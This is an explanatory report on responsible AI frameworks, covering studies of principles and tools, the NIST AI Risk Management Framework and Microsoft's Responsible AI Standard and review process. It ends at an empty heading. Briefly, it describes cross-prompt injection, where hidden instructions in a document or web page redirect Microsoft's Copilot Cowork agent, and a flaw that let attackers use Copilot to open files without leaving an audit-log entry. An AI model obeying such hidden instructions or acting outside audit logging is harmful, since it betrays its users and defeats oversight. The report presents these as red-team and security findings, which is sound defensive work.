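# Responsible AI design frameworks and how developers put them into practice

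## From principles to development procedures: the background

Responsible AI is the attempt to build and run artificial intelligence so that it benefits people and does them little harm. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, defines it as the practices by which people design, develop, deploy and govern AI systems in line with fundamental values. Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have published many documents meant to guide that work, most of them since 2016. They range from a page of ideals to detailed procedures.

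A principle is a general statement of what an AI system should be, such as fair or transparent, without instructions for achieving it. A responsible AI framework is a structured document that turns principles into goals, requirements or processes for an organisation or development team. A tool is a questionnaire, template, test or piece of software used to carry out part of a framework. A well-known example is the model card, a template on which developers record what a model is for, how well it performs and what its limits are.

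Authors draw these distinctions slightly differently. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, place frameworks closer to principles, as overarching guidance on the "what" and the "why", and reserve the "how" for tools. Yet their list of tools includes the US Government Accountability Office's Accountability Framework, which contains questions and procedures for auditors, so a document's title doesn't reliably show how much a developer can do with it.

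### The stages of a system and the people around it

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from the decision to build a system, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Kuehnert and colleagues divide it into nine stages. Suppose a company receives thousands of job applications and wants software that ranks CVs. At the value proposition stage, its managers ask whether such software would improve on the way recruiters work now. In problem formulation, the team defines a technical task, such as predicting which applicants a recruiter would invite to interview. This choice looks technical, but it is an ethical one because it makes past recruiters the standard of a good decision. The team then gathers old applications (data collection) and labels and cleans them (data processing). In statistical modelling, it chooses a type of model and fits it to the data. The team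 checks that the code runs properly (testing) and that accuracy and fairness reach the level the company has set for release (validation). Recruiters begin using the model in their daily work at deployment, and the team tracks how it behaves there (monitoring). In practice, the stages overlap and teams go back and forth between them.

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, including its builders, buyers, users and the people it affects. The recruiter is a user, while the applicant is an affected non-user, because the software changes her prospects although she never operates it. A person on benefits is in the same position when a city's software scores her, as in the system that Amsterdam built and later abandoned. Stakeholder involvement means engaging stakeholders during development to learn their needs and concerns, whether or not they get power over decisions. A one-hour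 interview with six applicants counts, and so would a panel of applicants with a veto. An impact assessment is a structured written analysis, made before release, of whom a system may affect and how the organisation will reduce the harm. Stakeholder involvement can inform the assessment, but a team can also write one without meeting anybody.

Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of ethics guidelines, puts both under one heading. In this report, transparency means openness about a system's existence, purpose, data, limits and ownership, while explainability is the degree to which a person can get understandable reasons for the system's output. A company may achieve one without the other. For example, it is being transparent when it tells applicants that software ranks their CVs. The system is explainable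 if a rejected applicant can find out why she ranked low, in terms she understands.

Developers have two technical ways to provide an explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings can serve as the explanation, such as a scoring sheet that gives two points for a relevant degree and one for each year of experience. For a model nobody can read directly, developers can apply a separate method that generates a post-hoc explanation after the model has produced its output. Because the explanation and the ranking then come from different procedures, somebody has to check that they agree.

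### One principle in four steps

Operationalisation is the work of turning a principle into requirements, tasks with an owner, and evidence that people did the tasks and that the tasks worked. For the CV tool it might go like this:

1. **Principle.** The CV-screening tool should be transparent.
2. **Requirement.** Before applying, every applicant can read a short notice in plain language, which states that software ranks CVs, what information it uses and whom to contact with questions.
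3. **Task with an owner.** The product manager writes the notice and has authority to hold back the release until it is on the application form.
4. **Evidence.** A dated copy of the form shows that the notice was there. A trial in which twenty applicants read it and then answer questions about it shows whether they understood.

Developers exercise most of their judgement when they turn a principle into a requirement. The company chose to be transparent to applicants, but a recruiter might need the reasons behind each ranking, and an auditor might need to know where the data came from. Published guidelines give little help with this choice. Jobin and colleagues found that many of them recommend more disclosure but differ widely on what to disclose. The suggestions include source code, the use of data, the limits of the system and the name of whoever is responsible. Two companies can therefore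 adopt the same principle in good faith and build quite different systems.

Organisations often have trouble with the later steps. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that few companies that publish principles define who is responsible for them in daily work, leaving a shared responsibility that hardly anyone owns. Evidence is also scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* draws on interviews with 24 practitioners, most of whom described their companies' approach as mainly reactive and driven chiefly by outside pressure. The article attributes this partly to a lack of measures of success. Organisations can also easily collect the wrong sort of evidence. A dated copy of the form, for example, shows that the product manager did her job but not whether any applicant read the notice.

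### The wave of principles and its critics

Codes of conduct for software developers are much older than the current interest in AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international professional society, adopted one in 1972. Large companies had ethics codes too. Ruster cites a 1990s study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American firms. They found that firms had readily adopted policies and codes, which cost little, but varied greatly in how far they acted on them, and that for many the code was largely symbolic.

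Organisations published many sets of principles and guidelines for AI in the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

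The issuers agreed less than these figures suggest. They differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. Only three of the 84 documents were written specifically for developers or designers, though another 24 were for the issuer's own members or staff, some of whom presumably wrote software. But 27 were for several groups at once and 13 named no audience, which makes precise instructions hard to write. The number of published sets of principles has since grown to over 160, according to *Responsible AI* (2026).

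Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against celebrating this consensus. Reviewers had noticed that AI principles closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, and the resemblance lent them some credit. Mittelstadt replied that principles work in medicine because of what surrounds them, and that AI development lacks four of those surroundings:

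- **A common aim.** Doctors share the goal of the patient's health and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, that is, a duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI companies and their employees owe their main duty of this kind to shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has rules that grew out of particular disasters, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared past.
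- **Proven methods of translation.** Ethics committees, licensing bodies and professional boards have spent decades turning medical principles into daily norms, and revising the norms.
- **Accountability.** Legal and professional mechanisms exist to hold a negligent doctor to account, and those for a developer are much weaker.

Mittelstadt's argument about translating principles into software is the most relevant to developers. Turning a principle into software requires mid-level norms and low-level requirements, which nobody can deduce from the principle without facts about the technology, its use and its setting. Somebody makes a value judgement at every stage. Mittelstadt therefore argues that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements written to implement it. A company with a CV tool cannot defend the wording of its notice by pointing out that 73 guidelines favour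 transparency. Concepts like fairness are harder still to translate, because people with sincere but different political views mean different things by the word and would write different requirements.

Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but argues that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to profit, and that no unified regime of this kind bound AI developers. He was writing before the EU AI Act, so this part of his argument is dated. His argument about translating principles into practice still applies, because a team must also interpret a legal requirement before it can build to it.

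By 2020 the problem was known as the principles-to-practices gap. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offered five explanations for it, including the divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools. As the remedy, they proposed impact assessments that cover many harms and allow people outside the development team to participate.

### Does reading a code change what developers decide?

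Reading a good set of principles may be enough to improve developers' decisions, in which case translating principles into procedures would matter less. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in an experiment. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States, seeking professionals with at least five years' experience. All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 34 students and 56 professionals to read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

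All participants then read 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma at work, and answered each by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Several vignettes came from posts on an online forum for programmers. In one vignette, the participant could copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 vignettes, among students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues could track which students had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page. Leaving out the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

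This is far from proof that codes are useless. The comparison group had also heard that its employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measures what the text of the code adds to a general appeal. In some dilemmas, the code had little room to make a difference. For example, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay late at the office, as did 27 of the 29 with it. In others, the sample was too small to show whether the code mattered. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 15 of the 29 students with the code picked one of the two options, compared with 12 of the 34 without it, which could be a real effect or chance. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited and that recording actual conduct would have been better than recording intentions. They also cite studies from other fields, some of which found that a code was associated with fewer unethical decisions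 and some of which did not.

A more suggestive side result came from a vignette that resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and kept pollution within the limits only during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to build the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing (p = 0.013). Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Even so, remembering a real case and its consequences may influence a developer more than reading a page of general duties.

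### What the tools cover

If a text on its own changes little, practical tools might do better, and many exist. Kuehnert and colleagues wanted to find out whom these tools serve and when. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of academic literature, with combinations of terms such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI assurance", and took the top 100 results for each. Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers. Five were reviews of tools, so the team added their contents to the pool. The team then removed the many papers on other subjects, such as the use of AI to audit company accounts, which left 416. Finally, they kept only works with a concrete method, a clear responsible AI purpose and an identifiable role or lifecycle stage, which left 226 tools.

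They then sorted every tool by the lifecycle stages it addresses and by six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers (who audit, pilot and integrate a model), end-users, and impacted communities. Two of the researchers first labelled a sample independently and agreed closely. The detailed percentages refer only to the 82 tools with some sign of validation. Validation here means evidence that a tool is usable or brings the benefit it promises, not the lifecycle stage of the same name. A tool can address several stages, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

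| Lifecycle stage | Share of the 82 validated tools that address it |
|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

The tools are spread even more unevenly across roles. Developers appear in 78.0% of the validated tools and designers in 53.7%, but leaders appear in only 18.3%, end-users in 11.0% and impacted communities in 9.8% (eight tools). Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, involves impacted communities when an organisation is deciding whether to build a system, and none involves end-users at that stage. Many of the tools that impacted communities can use work only after release, such as a browser extension that shows people who may be targeting them with political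 advertisements. By then, as Kuehnert and colleagues point out, the harm may already have happened. Only two validated tools, the Government Accountability Office's framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, span all nine stages.

The 82 validated tools are 36.3% of the total. (The article gives the remainder as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches its figure of 63.7%.) The standard for validation was low, because a test of the code or a hypothetical case study showing how the tool might work counted as well as a real pilot. Model cards qualified because of two such hypothetical cases. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research that found the emphasis on accuracy in model cards leads people to overlook other harms, although the cards' creators also meant them to serve affected communities.

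A count like this shows which stages of development have received the most publishing effort, but not which tools development teams use, because many companies keep their tools private and a published tool may have no users. A stage with few published tools does not necessarily need more. For example, a company deciding whether to build a CV ranker may need a meeting where people can reject the project more than it needs another template.

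The filters matter too, because Kuehnert and colleagues left out anything written for governments and tools built around a single explanation method, which would probably have added further tools to the modelling stage. Some of the imbalance among validated tools may also come from differences in how easy they are to validate. A developer can try a fairness measure on an existing dataset in an afternoon, while trying out a community jury requires members of a community to take part. Ease of validation can hardly be the whole explanation, since the researchers describe a similar concentration on designers, developers, data and modelling across the full collection.

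The 36.3% figure covers only what a tool's own documentation mentions and misses any later study by outsiders, so it is an unreliable estimate of how many tools work. It is a fair estimate of how often a developer who picks up a tool will find any evidence about it. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that busy organisations seldom look beyond the documentation.

### Whether "gap" is the right picture

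Some researchers doubt that more or better tools are the answer. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) proposes that designers instead build infrastructures to support people's work on values and ethics within technology production. *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) goes further and rejects the metaphor of bridging a gap, which implies that principles and practices are separate and fixed, with a straight path from one to the other. Ruster and Davis did fieldwork with three start-ups that had AI in their portfolios and were actively reworking their principles and practices. They found that principles and practices were intertwined, the work was not linear, and the values themselves changed with time and circumstance. Ruster's thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, suggests a hive or a jazz duet as a better image.

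Suppose, for example, that the CV tool's team tries its notice on applicants and learns that they care little about which information the software uses but want to know whether a person will ever read their CV. The team rewrites the requirement and, in doing so, changes its mind about what transparency is for. It has gone through the four steps in reverse order, which is not a mistake.

Three start-ups are a small sample, and probably a favourable one. In a small firm, the people who write the principles may well sit next to the people who write the code, and these firms had chosen to work on both. The separation between principles and development seems real for teams that receive their principles from a ministry or a distant head office, since only three of 84 documents were specifically for developers or designers.

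Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, provide the most useful test of the objection so far. They interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. They agree with Ruster and Davis that principles and practices shape each other, but they found ethical concerns dropping out at four points. Some people never perceived the problem. One interviewee, who had worked on data-driven investigations, had nothing to add when asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling. Others saw a concern but let something else outweigh it. For example, a specialist in dark-web intelligence put detection far above privacy. Others wanted to act but could not. One developer of a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour thought the work required long contact with its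 future users, but had neither the money nor the mandate for it and lost motivation. Finally, some concerns were incorporated into a design, but hardly anyone adopted it.

Other concerns carried through to the finished design. The makers of a support chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they built it without accounts, added a quick-exit button and had sessions reset after two hours of inactivity. These descriptions come from the interviewees, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch the systems in use or speak to survivors.

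If Ruster and Davis are right, principles are still being worked out during development, and a team that revises them partway through has not failed. But a company can still announce a principle without putting it into practice, and a rejected applicant who gets no reasons is not helped by the company's evolving idea of transparency. Mittelstadt's demand for justification at each step is, if anything, more pressing, because a team that can revise its principles can also quietly redefine transparency as whatever it has built. Outsiders can tell whether a revision was honest or merely convenient only if the team records what it took the principle to require, when that changed and why. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend such a record, including the concerns people raised, the trade-offs they made and the alternatives they rejected. They would also include the data a team decided not to collect, since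 an assessment of the finished system would not reveal that choice.

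## The NIST risk framework and Microsoft's internal standard

When hundreds of teams in one company interpret the same principles, their records are hard to compare unless the teams share a structure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published such a structure in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Microsoft aligns its own rules for developers with the framework, so readers can trace the same headings from NIST's document to Microsoft's products.

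NIST treats risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. It names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should work correctly and consistently, be safe, withstand attacks and failures, be accountable and transparent, be explainable and interpretable, protect privacy, and treat people fairly by keeping harmful bias in check. Most of these also appear in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected. The second half of the document, the Core, is more practical and describes what an organisation should have in place to achieve these characteristics.

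### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Each function contains categories, which are broad outcomes, and each category contains subcategories, which are narrower ones.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training for all its AI work | 6 | 19 |
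| Map | Establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it may affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead | 4 | 13 |

NIST words the subcategories as descriptions of a finished state. An organisation achieves Govern 2.1, for example, when it has documented who is responsible for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and its staff understand these responsibilities. The organisation decides how to get there, although NIST suggests actions in an online companion called the Playbook. NIST warns that the Core is neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence. NIST expects most users to start with govern, continue with map and then move back and forth between the functions as the system changes.

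Under govern, the company with the CV-ranking tool might document who is responsible for AI risks, train those people (Govern 2.2) and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3). Under map, the team would record the tool's purpose and likely effects (Map 1.1) and the financial or other harm its errors might cause (Map 3.2), such as a qualified applicant being missed because no recruiter ever opens their CV. By the end of map, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the tool.

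If it goes ahead, the team tests the tool in conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3) and evaluates its fairness (Measure 2.11). Under the manage function, someone decides whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether development or release should proceed (Manage 1.1). The company also considers alternatives without AI (Manage 2.1), such as hiring two more recruiters. It gives particular people the means and the responsibility to switch the tool off if its behavior is inconsistent with its intended use (Manage 2.4).

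Kuehnert and colleagues found few validated tools for deciding whether to build a system. The NIST framework raises that decision under both its map and manage functions, an advantage over most of what they collected, but it provides no test for when a system should not be built.

### Explanation and engagement in the Core

Only one of the 72 subcategories, Measure 2.9, deals with explanation by name. Under it, "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented", and people interpret its output in context so that they can use and govern the system responsibly. NIST's terms differ from those in this report. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as what the output means, given the system's purpose. For the CV tool, a list of the factors that raise or lower a score would help with explainability. A note telling recruiters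 that a score of 72 means "similar to people we interviewed before", rather than "likely to be good at the job", would help with interpretability.

NIST mainly considers a system's operators, overseers and users, and recommends tailoring descriptions to their role, knowledge and skill. The rejected applicant doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. The company could satisfy Measure 2.9 by explaining the model thoroughly to its recruiters and auditors, without telling her anything.

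Engagement with people outside the development team gets much more space. Nine subcategories bear on it directly:

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have in place |
|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | Policies and practices to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from outside the team on effects on individuals and society |
| Govern 5.2 | Mechanisms by which the team regularly builds "adjudicated feedback" from relevant AI actors into the system |
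| Map 5.2 | Staff and practices for regular engagement with relevant AI actors about positive, negative and unanticipated impacts |
| Measure 1.3 | Regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers, with consultation of users, affected communities and others "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |
| Measure 3.3 | Processes by which end users and impacted communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, with the results feeding into evaluation metrics |
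| Measure 4.3 | A record of measurable improvements or declines, drawing on field data and on consultation with relevant AI actors, including affected communities |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan for the released system that covers input from users and other relevant AI actors, and appeal and override |
| Manage 4.2 | Measurable activities for improving the system in its updates, including regular engagement with interested parties |
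| Manage 4.3 | Communication of incidents and errors to relevant AI actors, including affected communities |

The phrase "relevant AI actors" is open to interpretation. NIST uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI actors as those who play an active role in the AI lifecycle. An applicant ranked by software plays no such role. NIST elsewhere counts potentially affected people as AI actors, but as a separate audience that informs the main one. Only four of the nine subcategories name affected or impacted communities, all under measure and manage. In its introduction to map, NIST recommends engaging such communities, but adds that the extent may depend on the system's risk and the organisation's policies. A company could therefore fulfil Map 5.2 by talking only to its customers.

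Measure 1.3 ties consultation to the organisation's own tolerance for risk, so the company decides whether it needs to consult applicants, even though it might prefer not to. Measure 3.3 is more demanding because it includes a way to appeal. But an applicant will find it hard to challenge a low ranking without knowing the reasons for it, and Measure 2.9 doesn't clearly guarantee her an explanation.

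### A voluntary framework without thresholds

The framework is voluntary and "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their exact threshold values to human judgement. It also accepts that a system may have to give up some accuracy to become easier to interpret, or some interpretability to protect privacy. NIST says analysis can show how large such a trade-off is but cannot determine how to resolve it.

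Suppose two companies test the same CV-screening tool and find that it shortlists 20% of the men and 15% of the women, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. One company requires at least 80%, so it holds the release. The other requires only 70%, so it documents the remaining risk, as Manage 1.4 recommends, and releases the tool. Both have followed the framework, although the second company may well face greater legal risk.

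NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when its risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, but it goes no further towards setting a limit. This is reasonable, because a threshold that suits a hiring tool would make little sense for a system that predicts when a pump will fail. NIST instead tells organisations to follow whatever legal and professional criteria already exist in their field, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist. The drawback of this flexibility is that an outsider who learns that a company "uses the NIST framework" still knows little about how safe its products are.

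NIST states that using the framework alone won't give organisations the accountability, suitable incentives and commitment from senior managers that risk management needs to work. In 2023 it also left for future work whether using the framework makes AI systems measurably more trustworthy. NIST published the framework without evidence of such an effect, and most of the tools Kuehnert and colleagues counted also lacked this kind of evidence when they were released.

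### Where the revision stands

NIST always meant to update the framework and had planned a formal review by 2028, but politics brought the date forward. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the Core, this most obviously affects Govern 3, on diversity and inclusion in the workforce, and Map 1.2, under which the people who establish a system's context should reflect demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, may be affected too, although it doesn't mention the climate. The instruction doesn't cover appeals or consultation with affected communities.

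On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now also uses as the heading of an older topic page on its website, *Super intelligence* (2017). The draft is a major revision, since the agency's numbering rules allow the first digit to change only in that case. The graphic that accompanies the announcement still shows govern, map, measure and manage. Version 1.0 remains the finished version until NIST adopts a final text. The Playbook will follow later, according to the notice on *Measure*, NIST's page for that function.

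### Microsoft's Standard of 2022

Microsoft wrote the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019, before NIST had a framework, and published the second in June 2022. The second version was an unusually clear attempt to put principles into practice. It divided six principles into 17 goals: five for accountability; three each for transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety; two for privacy and security; and one for inclusiveness. Each goal had numbered requirements for the team building the system.

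The first accountability goal was an impact assessment. Teams had to complete it early, usually while defining the product, and have it reviewed. In it, they described the intended uses, stakeholders, possible benefits and harms, and how they would reduce the harms. They had to update it at least once a year, as well as whenever they added a use and before each new stage of release.

The three transparency goals were more specific than NIST's single subcategory on explanation:

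- **System intelligibility for decision making.** This applied to systems whose output informs decisions by or about people. The team had to identify both those who would make the decisions and those who would be subject to them, and design the system so that they could understand its intended uses and interpret its behaviour. It also had to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
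- **Communication to stakeholders.** The team had to publish information about what the system could and couldn't do, so that customers could decide whether it suited their purpose.
- **Disclosure of AI interaction.** People had to learn that they were dealing with an AI system, or with generated images, audio or video that might pass for real.

Only the first of these goals is about explainability in this report's sense, and the other two are about transparency. For a CV tool, the first goal would have required the team to document the applicant as someone subject to a decision and to plan how to check whether the people it had identified could understand the system. That goes well beyond telling teams to "be transparent", but it doesn't give applicants an enforceable right to reasons.

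### The re-engineered Standard

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to the Standard in 2023, then guidance on new capabilities, such as remembering users and operating a computer. It also published a separate policy for its most advanced models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a re-engineered Standard that combines the requirements, guidance and policy. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped write it, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, including the EU AI Act.

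The new Standard has a chapter for developers and another for deployers. The deployer chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies. The developer chapter distinguishes three layers: models, platform services that customers use to build and run AI, and finished applications. Each layer has core requirements that always apply. Scenario requirements cover special cases such as frontier models, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) and emotionally sensitive conversations.

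If the CV ranker were a Microsoft product, its language model would have to meet the core requirements for models, and the ranker itself would have to meet the core requirements for applications. If the ranker could also write to applicants and arrange interviews on its own, the requirements for agentic AI would apply too. Microsoft can revise the agentic requirements without revising the whole Standard, which is the main practical argument for the new structure.

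One of the scenarios, covered by the Sensitive Interactions Policy, is open-ended conversation in which a system remembers and adapts to a person across sessions. Teams must use techniques to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft has also drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which focuses more on how its models should behave than on how developers should proceed.

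Most of what Microsoft reports about transparency in 2025 and 2026 concerns information about its systems. It revised its templates for model cards and training data summaries, did more to prepare its products to mark generated content and record its origin, and published 20 cards for applications and platform services in 2026. Some products also link their answers to source material so users can check statements. None of these measures gives people the reasons for decisions that others make about them with the software's help.

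### A product's path to release

Microsoft's first core requirement at every layer is that teams "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. For generative AI, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements for the technology's level of risk. The 2022 Standard called the document at this stage an impact assessment, while the 2026 report describes risk assessments that draw on a central catalogue of dozens of risks.

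Automatic routing lets people without special training handle simple cases, but it depends on their answers. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that some developers never notice an ethical problem, and such developers may well answer honestly and still end up on the wrong route. Microsoft says it added quality controls to check that assessments suit the product.

Some products then need a Sensitive Use review. The team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could do any of the following:

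- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict, infringe or undermine human rights

A CV ranker seems to meet the first criterion. The office gives the team guidance on reducing the risks. Under the deployer chapter, a deployment in a category on the list of Restricted Uses can't go ahead.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings within a customer's Microsoft 365 software, went through such a review because of its agentic capabilities. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They identified several main risks, including cross-prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a document or web page that it will read. Microsoft reports that the product team's own subsequent tests showed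 "a higher degree of resistance", but doesn't give numbers or a baseline.

The team also changed what the agent could do. Cowork has only the access its user has, and it needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. This restriction protects affected non-users, since the employee may never have used the product.

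During testing, developers have to choose the kind of threshold that NIST leaves open. Microsoft describes one such choice for MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model. The team found that the model could depict children when the user hadn't asked for any, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team adjusted its filter's sensitivity so that the system would show children less often, knowing that this would also block some harmless pictures. It judged this acceptable because the potential harm was so serious. The account identifies the trade-off and the reason for the choice, but it would be more useful if it included the rates before and after the change.

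Before release, central assessment teams review the test results and the measures taken to reduce risk. Microsoft often releases products in phases. For example, it offered Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

Monitoring continues after release, and outsiders contribute a good deal to it. In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, external researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft reviewed more than 90 million records from a separate logging system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The pre-release checks had evidently missed the flaw, but Microsoft had kept the separate records, without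 which it could not have investigated.

### The figures for July 2025 to June 2026

Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews in these twelve months, out of over 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 30% involved agentic AI, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. Of those custom systems, nearly 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% for financial services. Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day.

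These figures are imprecise. Microsoft describes the 2,500 in one place as pre-release reviews and in another as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance, which could mean anything from a short exchange to a thorough examination. One summary in the report also applies the 30% share for agentic AI to the 2,500 generative AI releases instead of the 450 Sensitive Use cases, though the share may be correct for both.

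A more serious limitation is that these figures only measure work done. Microsoft doesn't report alongside them how many reviews led to a change, a delay or a cancellation. A rise in the number of reviews could mean closer scrutiny or just more product releases. Judging whether the process prevents harm would require knowing what the reviewers found, how the teams responded and what still went wrong. The incident figures help a little with the last question, but Microsoft doesn't connect them to earlier reviews of the same products.

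### Copilot Health and who had a say

Copilot Health is the clearest example of how Microsoft involves people outside a product team. In this part of the Copilot assistant, people can ask health questions and add their medical records and data from wearable devices. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two risks in particular. Answers might not be based on credible sources, and the system might answer without enough information about the person. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain and doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. An answer that is correct for most people could be dangerous for this user, because long flights raise the risk of blood clots.

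To deal with the first risk, the team adopted published criteria from the National Academy of Medicine for judging health sources, and added answer cards by Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. For the second, it designed the system to ask follow-up questions. Several groups took part in the work:

| Who took part | When | What they had a say in |
|---|---|---|
| Product team and Office of Responsible AI | At the risk review | Which risks to address |
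| Clinical and safety experts | During testing | The design of the automated tests |
| Microsoft's disability and accessibility teams | Early in development | Whether people of all abilities could use it |
| Over 250 licensed clinicians and some members of the public | Before release | Ratings of clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety |
| People from different socio-economic backgrounds | Before release | Feedback on expectations and safety |
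| Selected adult users in the United States | From May 2026 | Feedback on the released product |

This is substantial involvement compared with the tools in the previous section, few of which include end-users. The clinicians came from more than two dozen countries and could recognise a dangerous answer that an engineer would miss. Their work is a good example of NIST's Measure 1.3, under which domain experts and users contribute to assessments.

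According to Microsoft's website, the number 250 refers only to the licensed clinicians. The company doesn't say how many everyday users took part, what either group criticised, or what the team changed as a result.

The outsiders also joined only after Microsoft had decided to build the product, and the company reports no outside say in whether people should give a chatbot their medical records, what it should do with them or when it was ready for release. Some people who don't use the product but are affected by it weren't obviously represented either, such as a doctor whose patient arrives with Copilot's advice or a relative whose illness appears in a user's family history. Some of the clinicians may have considered the doctor's position, but Microsoft asked them about the product's quality.

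A company could reasonably reply that patients can't vote on every release, and that expert testing protects them better than a public meeting would. This is surely right for the calf-pain problem. But clinical expertise doesn't settle whether a commercial assistant should hold someone's medical records, and patients have as much right to an opinion on that as doctors or engineers.

### Google's launch reviews

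Google has also relied on reviews before launch, and an early account gives a rough breakdown of their outcomes, which Microsoft's figures lack. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote in *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* (2018) that the company had carried out more than 100 reviews. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts advised, and a council of executives took the hardest cases. Walker said, without giving exact numbers, that most projects were in line with the principles, that Google had modified some, and that it had held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service. Google's progress report of February 2025 uses NIST's four functions and describes requirements for both models and applications, with reviews by senior staff. In the same month, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance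 that violates international norms. After that change, reviewers could apply different rules to projects they would previously have had to reject.

### Authority over products

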